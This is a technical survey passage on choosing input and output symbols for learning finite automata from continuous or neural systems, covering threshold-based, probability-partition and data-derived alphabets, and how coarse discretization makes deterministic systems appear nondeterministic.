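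In one set of requirements, the speed must always stay below a limit, with nine limits from 100 to 120. Comparing the speed with each limit gives nine yes-or-no answers. A speed above 110 is also above 100, so only ten of the 512 combinations of answers occur, one for each range between or beyond the limits. A single automaton with these ten symbols is enough to check all nine requirements. In another set, the speed in third gear must be above a limit, with five possible limits. These give six speed ranges, each with third gear either engaged or not, so the automaton needs twelve symbols.

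The number of symbols also depends on what counts as a basic statement. *Automaton-Guided Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ho, Ilyes and colleagues, 2022) divides a state space in the same way, but to plan the motion of a known system rather than to learn an automaton. In its example, a vehicle moving in two dimensions must reach a rectangular goal and avoid a rectangular danger zone. If the basic statements are "in the goal" and "in the danger zone", there are three symbols: goal, danger and elsewhere. If each edge of the rectangles is a separate threshold, there are five ranges in one direction and three in the other, which gives 15 symbols.

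Ho and colleagues have to compute the regions explicitly, and for curved boundaries the worst-case amount of computation is doubly exponential in the number of dimensions. A learner avoids this computation because its mapper only evaluates the inequalities for each output the system produces.

Each new threshold can also add states. If the tank's level must never exceed 1.25, *full* splits into two symbols, one for levels from 1 to 1.25 and one for higher levels. With inputs of 0 and 0.25, the automaton then grows from five states to seven.

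Thresholds taken only from a safety requirement may give the learner no information until the violation happens. If each addition to the tank is 0.01, the first 99 additions all return *not full*. L*'s first hypothesis therefore has a single state and always outputs *not full*, and only a test with at least 100 additions can refute it. An extra threshold at 0.25 would change the output after 25 additions without adding states, since the automaton already needs a separate state for each of the 100 levels below 1. Similarly, six of the seven distance ranges in the platooning study don't indicate a crash, but they show the learner how close the trucks are.

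Storing the real-valued outputs along with the symbols lets the mapper relabel old recordings if a later requirement adds a new threshold, without running the simulator again. The learner still needs more queries if the new symbols reveal states that the old ones concealed. Someone with no requirement to start from can instead derive the boundaries from recorded data.

### When the output is a vector of probabilities

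Fixed ranges treat some nearly identical outputs differently. For example, a distance of 0.429 m counts as a crash, but one of 0.431 m does not. Treating outputs as equal whenever they are close enough may seem more natural. Researchers who learn automata from neural language models have tried both approaches.

A language model already has a finite input alphabet, because it reads sequences of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Its output is a vector containing the probability of each possible next symbol, including an end-of-text symbol. The network always computes the same vector for the same sequence, so it is behaviour-deterministic, even though text generated from it varies. A world model such as DreamerV3 also computes a distribution before drawing from it. If the learner read that distribution and supplied the drawn values itself, as it supplies the symbols of a text, the same methods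 could apply.

In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) learned automata from recurrent networks. Each state of these automata has a probability distribution for the next symbol, and each symbol leads to exactly one next state. A recurrent network can produce an unlimited number of distributions, so Weiss and colleagues treated two vectors of probabilities as equal if no probability differed by more than a tolerance t.

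This kind of equality is not transitive. Carrasco and colleagues give an example with two symbols and a tolerance of 0.15. The distribution (0.5, 0.5) is within the tolerance of both (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), but those two differ from each other by 0.2. A learner deciding which states to merge could group the middle distribution with either neighbour or with neither. For a three-state automaton with these distributions, one of the three options reduces it to two states and the other two leave all three, so the size of the resulting automaton depends on an arbitrary choice.

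Weiss and colleagues deal with this by clustering the prefixes in the table:

1. The learner forms initial clusters of prefixes whose rows are similar.
2. It splits any cluster in which the same next symbol leads to different clusters.
3. It splits the clusters further until all members of each cluster are within the tolerance of one another.
4. It repeats the second step, because the new splits may have created new conflicts.

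This clustering always works, since in the worst case every prefix gets its own cluster. But the result is not unique, so there is no single correct automaton for the learner to find.

The alternative is to divide the space of probability vectors into fixed regions in advance. Each vector lies in exactly one region, so "in the same region" is an equivalence relation, and if a matches b and b matches c, then a matches c. *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (2022) introduced a learner that divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and treats two vectors as equal if each probability falls into the same interval in both. Two such vectors differ by at most 1/κ in any entry, so seven intervals are enough to guarantee a tolerance of 0.15.

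Weiss and colleagues had considered this option but worried, correctly, that it would be too harsh at the edges of the intervals. With ten intervals, probabilities of 0.399 and 0.401 count as different, while 0.401 and 0.499 count as equal. This can create states that differ only by tiny numerical amounts.

In exchange, the learner gets a well-defined target. Carrasco and colleagues prove that if the partition distinguishes only finitely many classes of input sequences and equivalence queries are answered correctly, a version of L* terminates with the smallest automaton that matches the model. They also show that this guarantee fails when outputs are compared within a tolerance instead. Their counterexample is a model that alternates between (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) at increasingly long intervals. A one-state automaton that always outputs (0.5, 0.5) stays within the tolerance, but a learner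 that groups sequences by similarity would need infinitely many groups and could never find it. A fixed partition would not help here, because any partition that separates the two distributions also produces infinitely many classes.

Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023), in *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models*, extended the method to any fixed partition. One option is to compare only the ranking of the symbols, and another is to compare only the most likely symbol. They illustrate the options with a five-state automaton that has a different distribution in each state:

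| What the partition compares | Different outputs | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each probability is below 1/2 | 2 | 5 |
| The ranking of all symbols | 4 | 4 |
| The most likely symbol | 3 | 3 |

The partition with the fewest outputs needs the most states. Three of the five states share an output, but later outputs distinguish them. Merging regions of an existing partition cannot increase the number of states. But when two partitions have boundaries in different places, the number of outputs does not reliably predict the size of the automaton.

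Mayr and colleagues also tested the method on an LSTM trained on 1,400 short human DNA sequences called TATA boxes, which help control the activity of genes. Each of the four bases, A, C, G and T, is an input symbol:

| What the partition compares | States | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| Each probability, in ten intervals | 811 | 328 s |
| The ranking of all symbols | 299 | 130 s |
| The most likely symbol | 79 | 66 s |
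| Whether A and T together are at least as likely as C and G | 54 | 71 s |

All four automata passed a random test for equivalence with the network. The last partition comes from a biological question, since TATA boxes contain more A and T than C and G. Like thresholds taken from a formula, it makes the automaton keep only the distinction that someone wants to examine.

The method worked less well on an LSTM trained on 4,800 log files from a distributed file system, with a vocabulary of 30 symbols. Every run reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds before learning was complete. With three intervals per probability, the automaton had 660 states and an error rate of 3% on test logs. With five intervals, it had 3,014 states and an error rate of 80%. Part of this gap is to be expected, because picking the right interval is harder with five than with three. But the finer partition also produced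 many more states, and the learner ran out of time before it could finish distinguishing them.

The partition for this network can also be based on its intended use. An anomaly detector may flag a log entry if it is not among the r symbols to which the network assigns the highest probabilities. Two models with the same top r symbols after every sequence will then flag the same logs, even if their probabilities differ. With r = 3, Mayr and colleagues obtained an automaton with 1,616 states and an error rate of 23%, so a partition suited to the task does not necessarily make the automaton easy to learn.

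A still simpler output records only which symbols can come next. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) studies learning from this kind of information and notes that it can be used to learn the truncated support of a language model. Truncation is needed because neural language models typically give every symbol a nonzero probability. Without a cutoff, every symbol would always count as possible, and the automaton would have a single state.

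## Deriving symbols from data

When the requirements don't specify thresholds, a decision tree can find the ones in recorded data that best predict a known label, such as whether an alarm is on. A clustering algorithm can group similar measurements without labels, and a neural network can turn camera images into vectors that are easier to cluster. Researchers have tried all of these methods on network traffic, a flight simulation, small control benchmarks and robot demonstrations, but apparently not yet on a neural simulator.

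### Decision trees that predict the system's state

MELA, the passive learning tool from Ayoughi and colleagues, computes input symbols. The outputs of their intrusion detector are already discrete, because it always reports one of five states: Safe, Warning, Tending Warning, Tending Alert or Alert. The recorded inputs are the type of user (normal or attacker), the port, the protocol, the packet size, the number of network flows passing through the router and the number of flows without a reply. MELA turns them into symbols as follows:

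1. It keeps every input that the requirements refer to, which here is the type of user.
2. For each of the other inputs, it computes the information gain, which measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the detector's state. It keeps inputs whose gain exceeds the standard deviation of all the gains. Only the two flow counts passed this test.
3. For each flow count, it trains a decision tree to predict the state from that count alone. The tree repeatedly splits the range in two at the value that best separates the states.
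4. It adopts the cuts that border large and fairly pure leaves of the tree. In the experiments, a leaf had to contain at least 20% of the data, and at least 70% of its samples had to share one state.

For the number of flows, this gives cuts at 454 and 3,500, which separate the symbols *low*, *medium* and *high*. In one recorded trace, the detector is in Safe at 82 flows (*low*), in Warning at 767 (*medium*) and in Alert at 4,331 (*high*). Each input symbol of the automaton combines one value per input, so two types of user and three flow ranges make six symbols.

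The new symbols may make recorded traces conflict. Two traces conflict if they are identical up to some step and then have the same input symbol but different outputs. Ayoughi and colleagues illustrate this with two traces for an input whose middle range runs from 40 to 60. Both traces begin with an input of 35 and the same output. In one, the next input is 47 and the system enters state 1, while in the other, the next input is 52 and the system enters state 3. Since 47 and 52 have the same symbol, no deterministic machine can reproduce both traces.

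MELA responds by letting the trees grow deeper, to at most five levels, which might add a cut at 48. If this doesn't resolve every conflict, it repeatedly deletes the trace that conflicts with the most others until no conflicts remain. It deleted only 0.1% of the traces.

That figure is weaker evidence for the cuts than it seems. Ayoughi and colleagues also tested equal-width intervals, which cannot be refined, and lost only 0.1% of the traces there too. One likely reason is that two traces can conflict only if they are identical up to that point, and randomly generated traces tend to diverge early. Deleting even a few traces can also matter for safety, because a rare fault may appear only in those.

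### The same number of symbols with different cuts

MELA's main experiment used the version with equal-width intervals as its baseline, with the same inputs and number of intervals. Both were tested on the intrusion detector, which ran on a test network of three laptops, and on a Simulink model of an autopilot for a De Havilland Beaver aircraft. The autopilot's output shows whether the aircraft has met its requirement to reach a target altitude within 500 seconds, and its possible values are unsatisfied, satisfied and robustly satisfied.

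MELA's machine was smaller in all 15 comparisons, which include these five:

| System and numeric input | Input symbols, MELA | Input symbols, equal width | States, MELA | States, equal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (three states observed), flows | 5 | 5 | 3 | 290 |
| Detector (three states observed), flows without reply | 5 | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Detector (all five states observed), flows | 5 | 5 | 47 | 410 |
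| Autopilot climbing, pitch | 3 | 3 | 53 | 76 |
| Autopilot descending, throttle | 2 | 1 | 126 | 178 |

In the first row, the recordings contained only the outputs Safe, Warning and Alert. MELA learns Moore machines, which attach outputs to states, so three outputs require at least three states. MELA learned a machine with exactly three. The machine with 290 states has only 325 transitions, little more than one per state, so it is probably close to a copy of the recorded traces.

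Poor cuts could cause this. Suppose the highest recorded count were 9,000 flows. Three equal intervals would have boundaries at 3,000 and 6,000, and the lowest symbol would cover both the counts that MELA labels *low* and most of those it labels *medium*. The learner could then distinguish safe from suspicious traffic only by what had happened earlier in the trace, so it would need many more states.

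On average, MELA's machines had 53.79% fewer states and 44.62% fewer transitions, which Ayoughi and colleagues combine into a reduction of 49.20%. Both versions started with the same number of intervals, but their final alphabets were the same size in only seven comparisons. In those seven, MELA's machines had about 59% fewer states on average, so the difference in alphabet size doesn't explain the advantage.

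The machines were also 41.71% more accurate on average, where accuracy is the percentage of new traces that a machine reproduces from beginning to end. On 500 test traces from the detector, seven of MELA's nine machines reached 100%. For the autopilot, the three climbing machines reached 100% and the three descending machines reached 86.96%, but there were only six test traces for each case. No share of six traces equals 86.96%, so this number must measure something finer than whole traces. MELA was significantly more accurate in nine of the 15 comparisons.

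In the throttle comparison, the baseline had a single symbol for the throttle, which carries no information, and produced a machine with 178 states and 178 transitions. Each state has exactly one outgoing transition, so the machine's output depends only on how much time has passed and never on the throttle. The number of states alone would not reveal this, because the baseline's machine for the pitch input has only 59 states and does respond to its input.

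MELA and the baseline had alphabets of the same size, so MELA didn't do better simply because it had more symbols. But the comparison doesn't show that MELA is better than a knowledgeable engineer. Ayoughi and colleagues call the baseline expertise-based, although experts chose only its inputs. Its boundaries divide a range evenly, whereas an expert who knew that the detector reacts at around 500 flows would put a cut there. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of using the state labels from the effect of placing cuts where there is plenty of data. Intervals that each contain the same number of samples would have tested this, because they depend on where the data lies and not on the labels.

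The choice of input can matter as much as the cuts. With MELA's own cuts, using the number of flows as input gave an automaton with three states, while using the number of flows without a reply gave one with 19. But 34 of the 36 combinations of requirement, attack type and traffic level had the same verdict for every set of inputs checked. Half of the 36 held only vacuously, though, because the situation the requirement covers never arose.

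MELA relies on the current input being a good predictor of the current state, which it is for flow counts but not for the tank. In long recordings, the tank is full at nearly every step regardless of the latest input, so a tree given only that input has almost no differing states to separate. The tree could find the right cut if it were given the running total of the inputs, but someone would have to know that the total matters. MELA also examines each input separately, so it can miss one that matters only in combination with another.

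### Clusters of observed states

Tappler and Muškardin needed to derive only output symbols, because the actions in their four benchmarks are already discrete. In Mountain Car, for example, the only actions are accelerating left, accelerating right and doing nothing. Their method, CASTLE, derives the output symbols from observations, which are vectors of two to eight real numbers.

CASTLE starts with 2,500 episodes recorded from an agent already trained with deep reinforcement learning. If the observations have many dimensions, it first reduces the number of dimensions in one of two ways. Linear discriminant analysis finds the directions that best separate the states in which the agent chose different actions. In the semi-manual alternative, a researcher proposes a few features and trains small decision trees to predict the agent's action. If the trees predict about as well from these features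 as from the full observation, the features are considered sufficient.

Next, CASTLE rescales the data and applies k-means, an algorithm that places k centres so that the squared distances from the data points to their nearest centres are small. Each data point's symbol is the number of its nearest centre. CASTLE also adds the label *init* to the first state of every episode, *goal* to successful final states and *bad* to failures, including running out of time. A goal state nearest to centre 15 therefore has two labels, *15* and *goal*.

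A passive algorithm then learns a Markov decision process, a machine whose transitions have probabilities. In the learned process, no two successors of the same state and action have the same labels. A model checker computes the policy with the highest probability of reaching a goal state. CASTLE tries this policy in the environment, adds the new episodes to its data and learns again. In most experiments it did this 25 times, with 50 episodes each time.

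These are the results, averaged over five runs:

| Benchmark | Reduction | Clusters | States | Average reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | hand-made features | 512 | 1,122 | 213 | 81% |
| LunarLander | discriminant analysis | 512 | 1,100 | 103 | 35% |
| Acrobot | hand-made features | 256 | 472 | −113 | 42% |
| Acrobot | discriminant analysis | 256 | 482 | −156 | 4% |
| Mountain Car | none | 256 | 363 | −136 | 42% |
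| CartPole | none | 128 | 213 | 195 | 88% |

Success in LunarLander means landing in the right area. In Acrobot it means swinging a two-part pendulum up to a target height within 100 steps. With a limit of 130 steps, the rates rise to 82% and 35%. In CartPole it means balancing a pole for 195 steps. The 42% for Mountain Car must refer to something harder than reaching the top of the hill, since Tappler and Muškardin write that their policies do this easily. They compared the reward in Mountain Car with the recorded agent's average of −110.

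Clustering makes the models much smaller. Every recorded observation was different, so without clustering the initial models would have had between 210,000 and 560,000 states. The final models have more states than clusters because the learner splits a cluster when the same symbol leads to different futures. It can therefore correct some k-means mistakes, provided that earlier symbols distinguish the cases.

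The best results relied on human help. The LunarLander policy that beat two of three deep reinforcement learning agents used hand-made features. With the automatic reduction, the landing rate fell from 81% to 35%, despite the same number of clusters and nearly the same number of states. Neither policy crashed, and when the lander failed to land, it usually hovered near the landing site.

Both kinds of reduction keep whatever helps predict the agent's actions. This makes sense for computing a control policy but is risky for a safety analysis. If an agent ignores a hazard, the measurement that reveals the hazard doesn't help predict what the agent does, so the reduction may discard it. The rewards may not show that the measurement is missing, because they depend only on the situations the new policy visits.

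In a later version, published at a software testing conference in 2024, Tappler and Muškardin used the learned models to test pairs of deep reinforcement learning agents. The tests showed significant differences in how often the agents failed. Finding such differences doesn't require a very accurate model, because the failures occur in the real environment and the model only helps choose the tests.

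The number of clusters must also be chosen. In Mountain Car and CartPole, more clusters led to higher rewards, but learning took longer. A finer alphabet did worse in *Automata Learning for Automated Test Generation of Real Time Localization Systems* (2021). Plambeck, Schyga and colleagues pushed a trolley with a laser scanner around a hall and learned how its orientation affects the error in its estimated position. The automaton reproduced all three validation samples when the orientation was divided into four sectors, but only two with six sectors and one with eight.

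Three samples are very few, but the amount of data available is a plausible explanation for the difference. Plambeck and colleagues learned from five samples, so each additional symbol left less data for each transition. CASTLE had thousands of episodes and collected more during learning. A neural simulator can easily produce more data, which favours a finer alphabet, at least where its predictions are reliable.

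### From robot camera images to symbols

*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) learns a robot's control policy, so the automaton's inputs are observations and its outputs are actions. It passes each image through a neural network before clustering, because clustering the pixels directly would mostly group images by lighting and background.

An encoder turns each camera image and the robot arm's position into a single vector with several hundred entries. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then finds dense groups of vectors, and each group becomes an input symbol. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN does not need the number of groups in advance and can mark isolated vectors as noise.

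An extension of L* finds the states without querying the robot. A recurrent network compresses each history of symbols and actions into a vector of 64 numbers, and histories with similar enough vectors count as the same state. To answer a query, the learner searches the recorded demonstrations for similar histories and looks up what happened next. If the next history resembles no known state, the learner adds a new state for it. Combinations that never occur in the demonstrations have no transition.

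This similarity, like the tolerance Weiss and colleagues used for probability vectors, is not transitive, so the states may depend on the order in which the learner examines the histories.

Each transition stores the average of the actions recorded for it. This average is too coarse for precise work such as inserting a peg, so another network computes a correction from the current image. Training this network also changes the encoder. The method then clusters the new vectors and learns a new automaton, so the alphabet changes from one round to the next.

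With about 400 demonstrations per task in simulation, the robot stacked two cubes in 76.0% of attempts and inserted a peg in 63.2%, compared with 73.6% and 53.1% for the best of five other methods. On a real robot with about 25 demonstrations per task, Pan and colleagues compared their 23-million-parameter policy with π0.5, a general-purpose robot model with 3.4 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on the same tasks.

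| Task | Automaton with correction | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking Lego bricks | 88% | 59% |
| Sorting cans by colour | 94% | 76% |
| Moving a clothes hanger | 94% | 65% |

These success rates show that the automaton is useful for control, but they don't measure how accurately it describes the robot's behaviour. They are for the automaton and the correction network combined, and the network can compensate for a poor automaton. A safety analysis would also require measuring how often the automaton alone predicts the next symbol and roughly the right action.

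The alphabet also depends heavily on the encoder. For the peg task, three encoders produced three different automata. Pan and colleagues accept this because they regard the best abstraction as the one that leads to the best policy. They also acknowledge that the structure is sensitive to parameters such as the similarity threshold. A language model generated the names of the phases, such as "Hold", from representative images. These names help readers follow the diagram, but they don't define which images belong to each cluster.

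### The discrete codes inside a world model

Some world models already contain symbols of a kind. In DreamerV3, the random variable z consists of categorical variables, each taking one of a fixed number of values. According to *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), a standard version of DreamerV3 has a state of 1,536 numbers, of which 1,024 describe the categorical variables and 512 form the recurrent state. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) presents another world model with discrete codes. A learner could read these codes directly, without clustering.

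No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used such codes as the alphabet for automata learning. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) studies discrete codes for a network's internal representations and argues that they make the content easier to inspect and to test statistically, but it doesn't learn an automaton from them.

One obstacle is the number of possible codes. The 1,024 numbers usually stand for 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which allows 32³², or about 10⁴⁸, codes. Even if the model uses only a tiny fraction of them, most codes in any recording would appear only once, like the raw observations in CASTLE. A learner could use one or two of the variables as its output, but someone would first have to find out which variables carry the relevant information.

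The codes also leave out the recurrent part of DreamerV3's state, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains. An output alphabet doesn't need the whole state, but treating each code as a state of the automaton would be a mistake, because two situations with the same code may have different futures.

Interpreting the codes may be the harder problem. The world model learned them to predict images and rewards, so to express "the distance never falls below 0.43 m" in these codes, one must first find out which of them correspond to short distances. A second training run could also assign the codes differently. DreamerV3's predictions of the reward and of whether the episode continues are easier to interpret. They could provide the labels that MELA's trees need or the *goal* and *bad* labels that CASTLE adds.

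The most similar work to this idea comes from verification rather than automata learning. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) compresses three- and six-dimensional systems into two dimensions, divides the compressed space into regions and determines which regions can follow one another. It enlarges the regions to allow for errors, so the finite model covers everything the system can do. A model checker then sorts the regions into those from which the system certainly reaches the goal while avoiding obstacles, those from which it certainly doesn't, and those that remain undecided. CASTLE's clusters have no such error bounds, and it is an open question whether such bounds would be tight enough to be useful for a world model with 1,536 dimensions.

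### Similarity, labels and safety thresholds

K-means can miss the tank's threshold of 1 between *not full* and *full* because it doesn't use those outputs to place its boundaries. Suppose the recorded levels are spread evenly from 0 to 2. With three clusters, the boundaries fall at about 0.67 and 1.33, so the middle symbol covers both full tanks and tanks that are not full. With two clusters, the boundary falls at 1, but only because 1 is the middle of the range.

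A decision tree trained on these labels would put its cut close to 1, but not necessarily at it. If every input in the recordings was 0 or 0.25, the highest level labelled *not full* is 0.75 and the lowest labelled *full* is 1. Many tree programs would place the cut halfway between them, at 0.875, so a tank at level 0.9 would count as full. More varied data would narrow the gap. Rare events are harder for a tree to separate. The trucks crashed in only about 1% of the tests during automata learning, far below the 20% of the data that MELA requires in a leaf. MELA would keep a cut between crashes and safe driving only if the leaf on the safe side qualified.

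A tree also preserves only the distinctions in the label it is trained to predict. MELA's cuts for the intrusion detector show when the detector changes state, which may differ from when an attack harms the network. If the detector reacts too late, the cuts will be too high. Clustering avoids this kind of error, but it may use most of its symbols for irrelevant differences, particularly in images.

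Data-derived symbols also carry little information about situations outside the data. K-means assigns every observation to the nearest centre, however far away it is. If an active learner drives a neural simulator into a region where its predictions are nonsense, the outputs still receive familiar symbols, and the automaton doesn't show the error. A clustering algorithm that can label points as noise, such as HDBSCAN, could give these outputs a separate symbol. For one Lego experiment, Pan and colleagues instead assigned the noise points to the nearest cluster. This is reasonable for a controller that always has to act, but in a safety analysis it would hide the warning that the noise label provides.

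The simplest remedy is to add known safety thresholds by hand after the data has determined the other boundaries, much as CASTLE does with its *goal* and *bad* labels. A threshold splits only the clusters that lie on both sides of it, so it can at most double the alphabet. For a single quantity such as the tank's level, it adds one symbol, so the three clusters become four, with boundaries at 0.67, 1 and 1.33.

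## How discretization makes a deterministic system look nondeterministic

Suppose the tank's only input symbol is *pour*, which stands for any u greater than 0 and up to 0.5. Pouring 0.5 twice brings the level to 1, so the outputs are *not full* and then *full*. Pouring 0.2 twice brings it to 0.4, so both outputs are *not full*. The learner sent *pour, pour* both times and received different outputs, although the tank is deterministic.

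This is a conflict, like those between MELA's recorded traces. L* cannot store a conflict in its table, and LearnLib, the learning software that Aarts and colleagues used, crashes when one occurs. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) studies how an active learner can recover from one.

As with the range of values for *add*, the conflict stays hidden if the mapper always sends the same amount. If it draws amounts uniformly at random, the second pour practically never fills the tank, because both amounts would have to be exactly 0.5. But the third pour fills it in one run in six, so a conflict soon appears there.

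### One value per symbol

An input word cannot produce different output words in different runs if the system is deterministic, each input symbol has one fixed value, and the reset always restores exactly the same state. The word then determines the concrete inputs. Because every run starts in the same state, these inputs determine the concrete outputs, which in turn determine the output symbols, however coarse those symbols are.

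*Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* describes the same effect for deterministic machines whose transitions have conditions such as x > 0. Restricting such a machine to finitely many inputs gives a deterministic finite machine that matches the original exactly on those inputs. Unlike the tank, however, these machines have finitely many states to begin with. Fixing the tank's input values removes the conflicts but does not limit the number of states in advance.

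With inputs of 0 and 1/n, the automaton for the tank needs n + 1 states. There are n possible levels below 1, which are 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n. Filling the tank from level k/n takes n − k additions, so for any two of these levels, some number of additions fills the tank from one but not the other. The full tank is one more state, because an input of 0 returns *full* there and *not full* at every other level. Halving the step size roughly doubles the number of states. If the learner controls and observes two independent tanks together, the automaton needs (n + 1)² states, or 10,201 for steps of 0.01.

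Adding input values can also add states. The tank needs six states for the inputs 0 and 0.2, and seven if 0.5 is added. The unfinished platooning model, whose input symbols also had fixed values, had the same difficulty.

This problem could be worse with a neural simulator, because two different input sequences will rarely leave a network with exactly the same vector of real numbers. Longer queries may therefore keep revealing new states. The tank has fewer states because different inputs can lead to the same level, as one pour of 0.5 and two pours of 0.25 do.

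### Where conflicts come from

If any of the three conditions fails, conflicts become possible. The tank can illustrate each source:

| Source | Example | Pattern in the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols that cover many values | *pour* means 0.5 in one run and 0.2 in the next | Repeating the same numbers gives the same outputs, but other numbers with the same symbols give different ones |
| Varying initial states | Emptying the tank leaves a little water behind | The same numbers give different outputs, often only near a threshold or after many steps |
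| Hidden memory that survives a reset | A valve clogs slightly with each use | The outputs depend on which queries came before |
| Random sampling inside the model | Each addition has a random error | The same numbers give varying outputs, whatever came before |
| Traces recorded under uncontrolled inputs | Rain falls into the open tank | Traces with the same recorded inputs differ, depending on the weather |

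Very small differences in the initial state can change a deterministic system's later outputs. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* describes a deterministic recurrent network with three state units that outputs A if the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen ran it from 1,000 starting points within a ball of radius 0.01. The outputs agreed until the seventh step, when the first unit was below zero for some points and above zero for others. By the fiftieth step, the points had spread over the whole region in which the network moves. A more precise reset would only delay the disagreement, because nearby states move apart exponentially. Rounding can have the same effect in a neural simulator, since graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

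Other recurrent networks are more stable. *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) grouped the states of trained networks into clusters and never found two states in one cluster that led to different clusters on the same input. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) also found deterministic transitions between clusters in networks trained with noise. But these networks had learned regular languages, which finite automata can recognize by definition. A network that simulates a physical process may have no finite automaton to converge to.

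Hidden memory can come from the software around a network, for example if the program fails to clear the recurrent state between queries. It can also come from the random number generator. If an experimenter sets the seed only when the program starts, the generator continues from its last position after each reset, so the same query can give a different answer. Setting the seed again at every reset prevents this.

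Nondeterminism can also come from random sampling in the system itself rather than from the alphabet. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (2022) proves that one type of network, which draws its next state from a finite set of learned states, has the same transitions as a probabilistic automaton. These become the transitions of a deterministic automaton as the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, approaches zero. One could similarly make a world model deterministic by always taking the most likely value, but this changes the behaviour being learned. If a collision has a 10% probability in some situation, the modified model will never produce one there.

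Recorded traces often omit information that affects the output. Plambeck and colleagues kept only the orientation of their trolley as input, although they expected factors such as lighting to affect the error too. They also merged consecutive identical observations, so a long stretch facing north looks the same as a short one. They acknowledge that they assumed, without proof, that a Mealy machine would fit. Ayoughi and colleagues used an autopilot simulation with wind and turbulence, but the automaton's input symbols include neither.

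### Tests that tell the causes apart

The most useful test is to replay the same concrete inputs. This requires the mapper to log every number it sends, because it might turn the same symbols into different numbers the next time. For the tank, an experimenter would alternate between the sequences 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, 0.2. If the first always ends in *full* and the second never does, the conflict comes from the range of values that *pour* covers.

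This test should compare the concrete outputs, not just their symbols. Levels of 0.500 and 0.503 both count as *not full*, but the difference between them shows that the run is not repeatable. If the cause is a rare event, even many repetitions may miss it. An event that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 37% chance of not occurring in 100 repetitions.

If identical inputs do give different outputs, the experimenter can remove the possible causes one at a time:

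1. Set the random seed at every reset. If the outputs stop varying, the cause was random sampling.
2. Restart the program before each run as well. If this helps, some memory was surviving the reset. Running the same sequence after different queries can confirm it.
3. Save the complete internal state after one reset and load it before each run. If this helps, the reset was producing different initial states.
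4. If the outputs still vary, look for uncontrolled inputs and differences in rounding.

None of these steps is possible with only recorded traces, but someone can still check whether a conflict disappears when a discarded variable, such as wind speed, is added to the input. If nobody recorded that variable, its effect is indistinguishable from randomness.

Kolen considers it very difficult, and probably intractable, to distinguish a nondeterministic system with few states from a deterministic one with many. This is reasonable if the observer sees only sequences of symbols. The problem is much easier if the observer can reset the system exactly and replay the logged concrete inputs, because a deterministic system must then repeat its run exactly.

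A disagreement between a hypothesis and a test can also mean that the hypothesis is wrong. Aarts and colleagues check this by running the same abstract test with different concrete values. Their tool uses only new parameter values while it builds a hypothesis, so conflicts first appear in the testing phase, when values can repeat. In one test of the internet call protocol SIP, the system answered four messages with a final response of 200 (success), but the hypothesis predicted 481 (no such call). When the tool sent the same four types of message with all values distinct, the response was 481, so the hypothesis was correct for distinct values and the symbols were too coarse. If the response had still been 200, the hypothesis would have been wrong.

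The same check works for the tank. If the learner always used 0.5 for *pour*, it would hypothesize that two pours fill the tank. A test with 0.2, 0.2 contradicts this. Rerunning the test with 0.5, 0.5 gives *full*, as predicted, so the contradiction comes from using the same symbol for both amounts.

The cause matters because different causes need different remedies. *Automata Learning with Automated Alphabet Abstraction Refinement* (Howar, Steffen and Merten, 2011) describes a method that splits symbols automatically when conflicts appear, but it converges only if the concrete system is deterministic. If the system samples at random, the method can keep splitting symbols without ever removing the conflict.

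The usual remedy for noise is to repeat each query several times and take the most common answer. Ferreira and colleagues point out that too few repetitions leave errors in the data and too many take too long. They distinguish output noise, which changes only the recorded output, from input noise, which changes what the system receives. If the tank receives 0 instead of 0.25, every later level is too low, whereas misreading one output doesn't affect the next.

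Ferreira and colleagues' method stores all observations outside the learner and discards only those that contradict newer or more frequent ones. In experiments on more than 30 benchmark systems with artificial noise, it learned the correct model in 95.5% of cases, compared with 79.5% for the standard approach.

Majority voting can be dangerous when coarse symbols cause the conflict. Suppose the mapper draws each pour at random, and the learner repeats *pour, pour, pour* five times. The third pour fills the tank in a sixth of all runs, so in about 96% of cases the majority answer is *not full* and the automaton would show three pours as safe.

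### Finer output symbols cannot remove a conflict

Using finer output symbols cannot resolve a conflict if the input symbols stay the same. Suppose two runs have the same input word, but at step k their concrete outputs o and o′ have different coarse symbols. A finer set of output symbols divides the coarse ones, so each fine symbol belongs to exactly one coarse symbol. The fine symbols of o and o′ must therefore differ too, and the conflict at step k remains.

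Finer symbols can create new conflicts. Suppose *not full* splits into *low* for levels below 0.5 and *medium* for levels from 0.5 up to 1. Pouring 0.5 twice now gives *medium, full*, and pouring 0.2 twice gives *low, low*. The two runs, which previously differed only at the second step, now also differ at the first.

Merging output symbols can remove a conflict, but the automaton then no longer distinguishes the merged outputs. If *full* and *not full* become one symbol, a one-state automaton describes the tank without conflicts but cannot be used to tell when the tank is full.

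For the tank with *pour*, the output conflicts disappear only if every level has the same symbol. Suppose two levels x and y have different symbols. For a large enough N, both x/N and y/N are at most 0.5, so N equal pours can reach either level, and the same input word has two different final outputs. For example, moving the threshold for *full* from 1 to 2 removes the conflict at the second pour but leaves one at the fourth.

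### Models that also use past outputs

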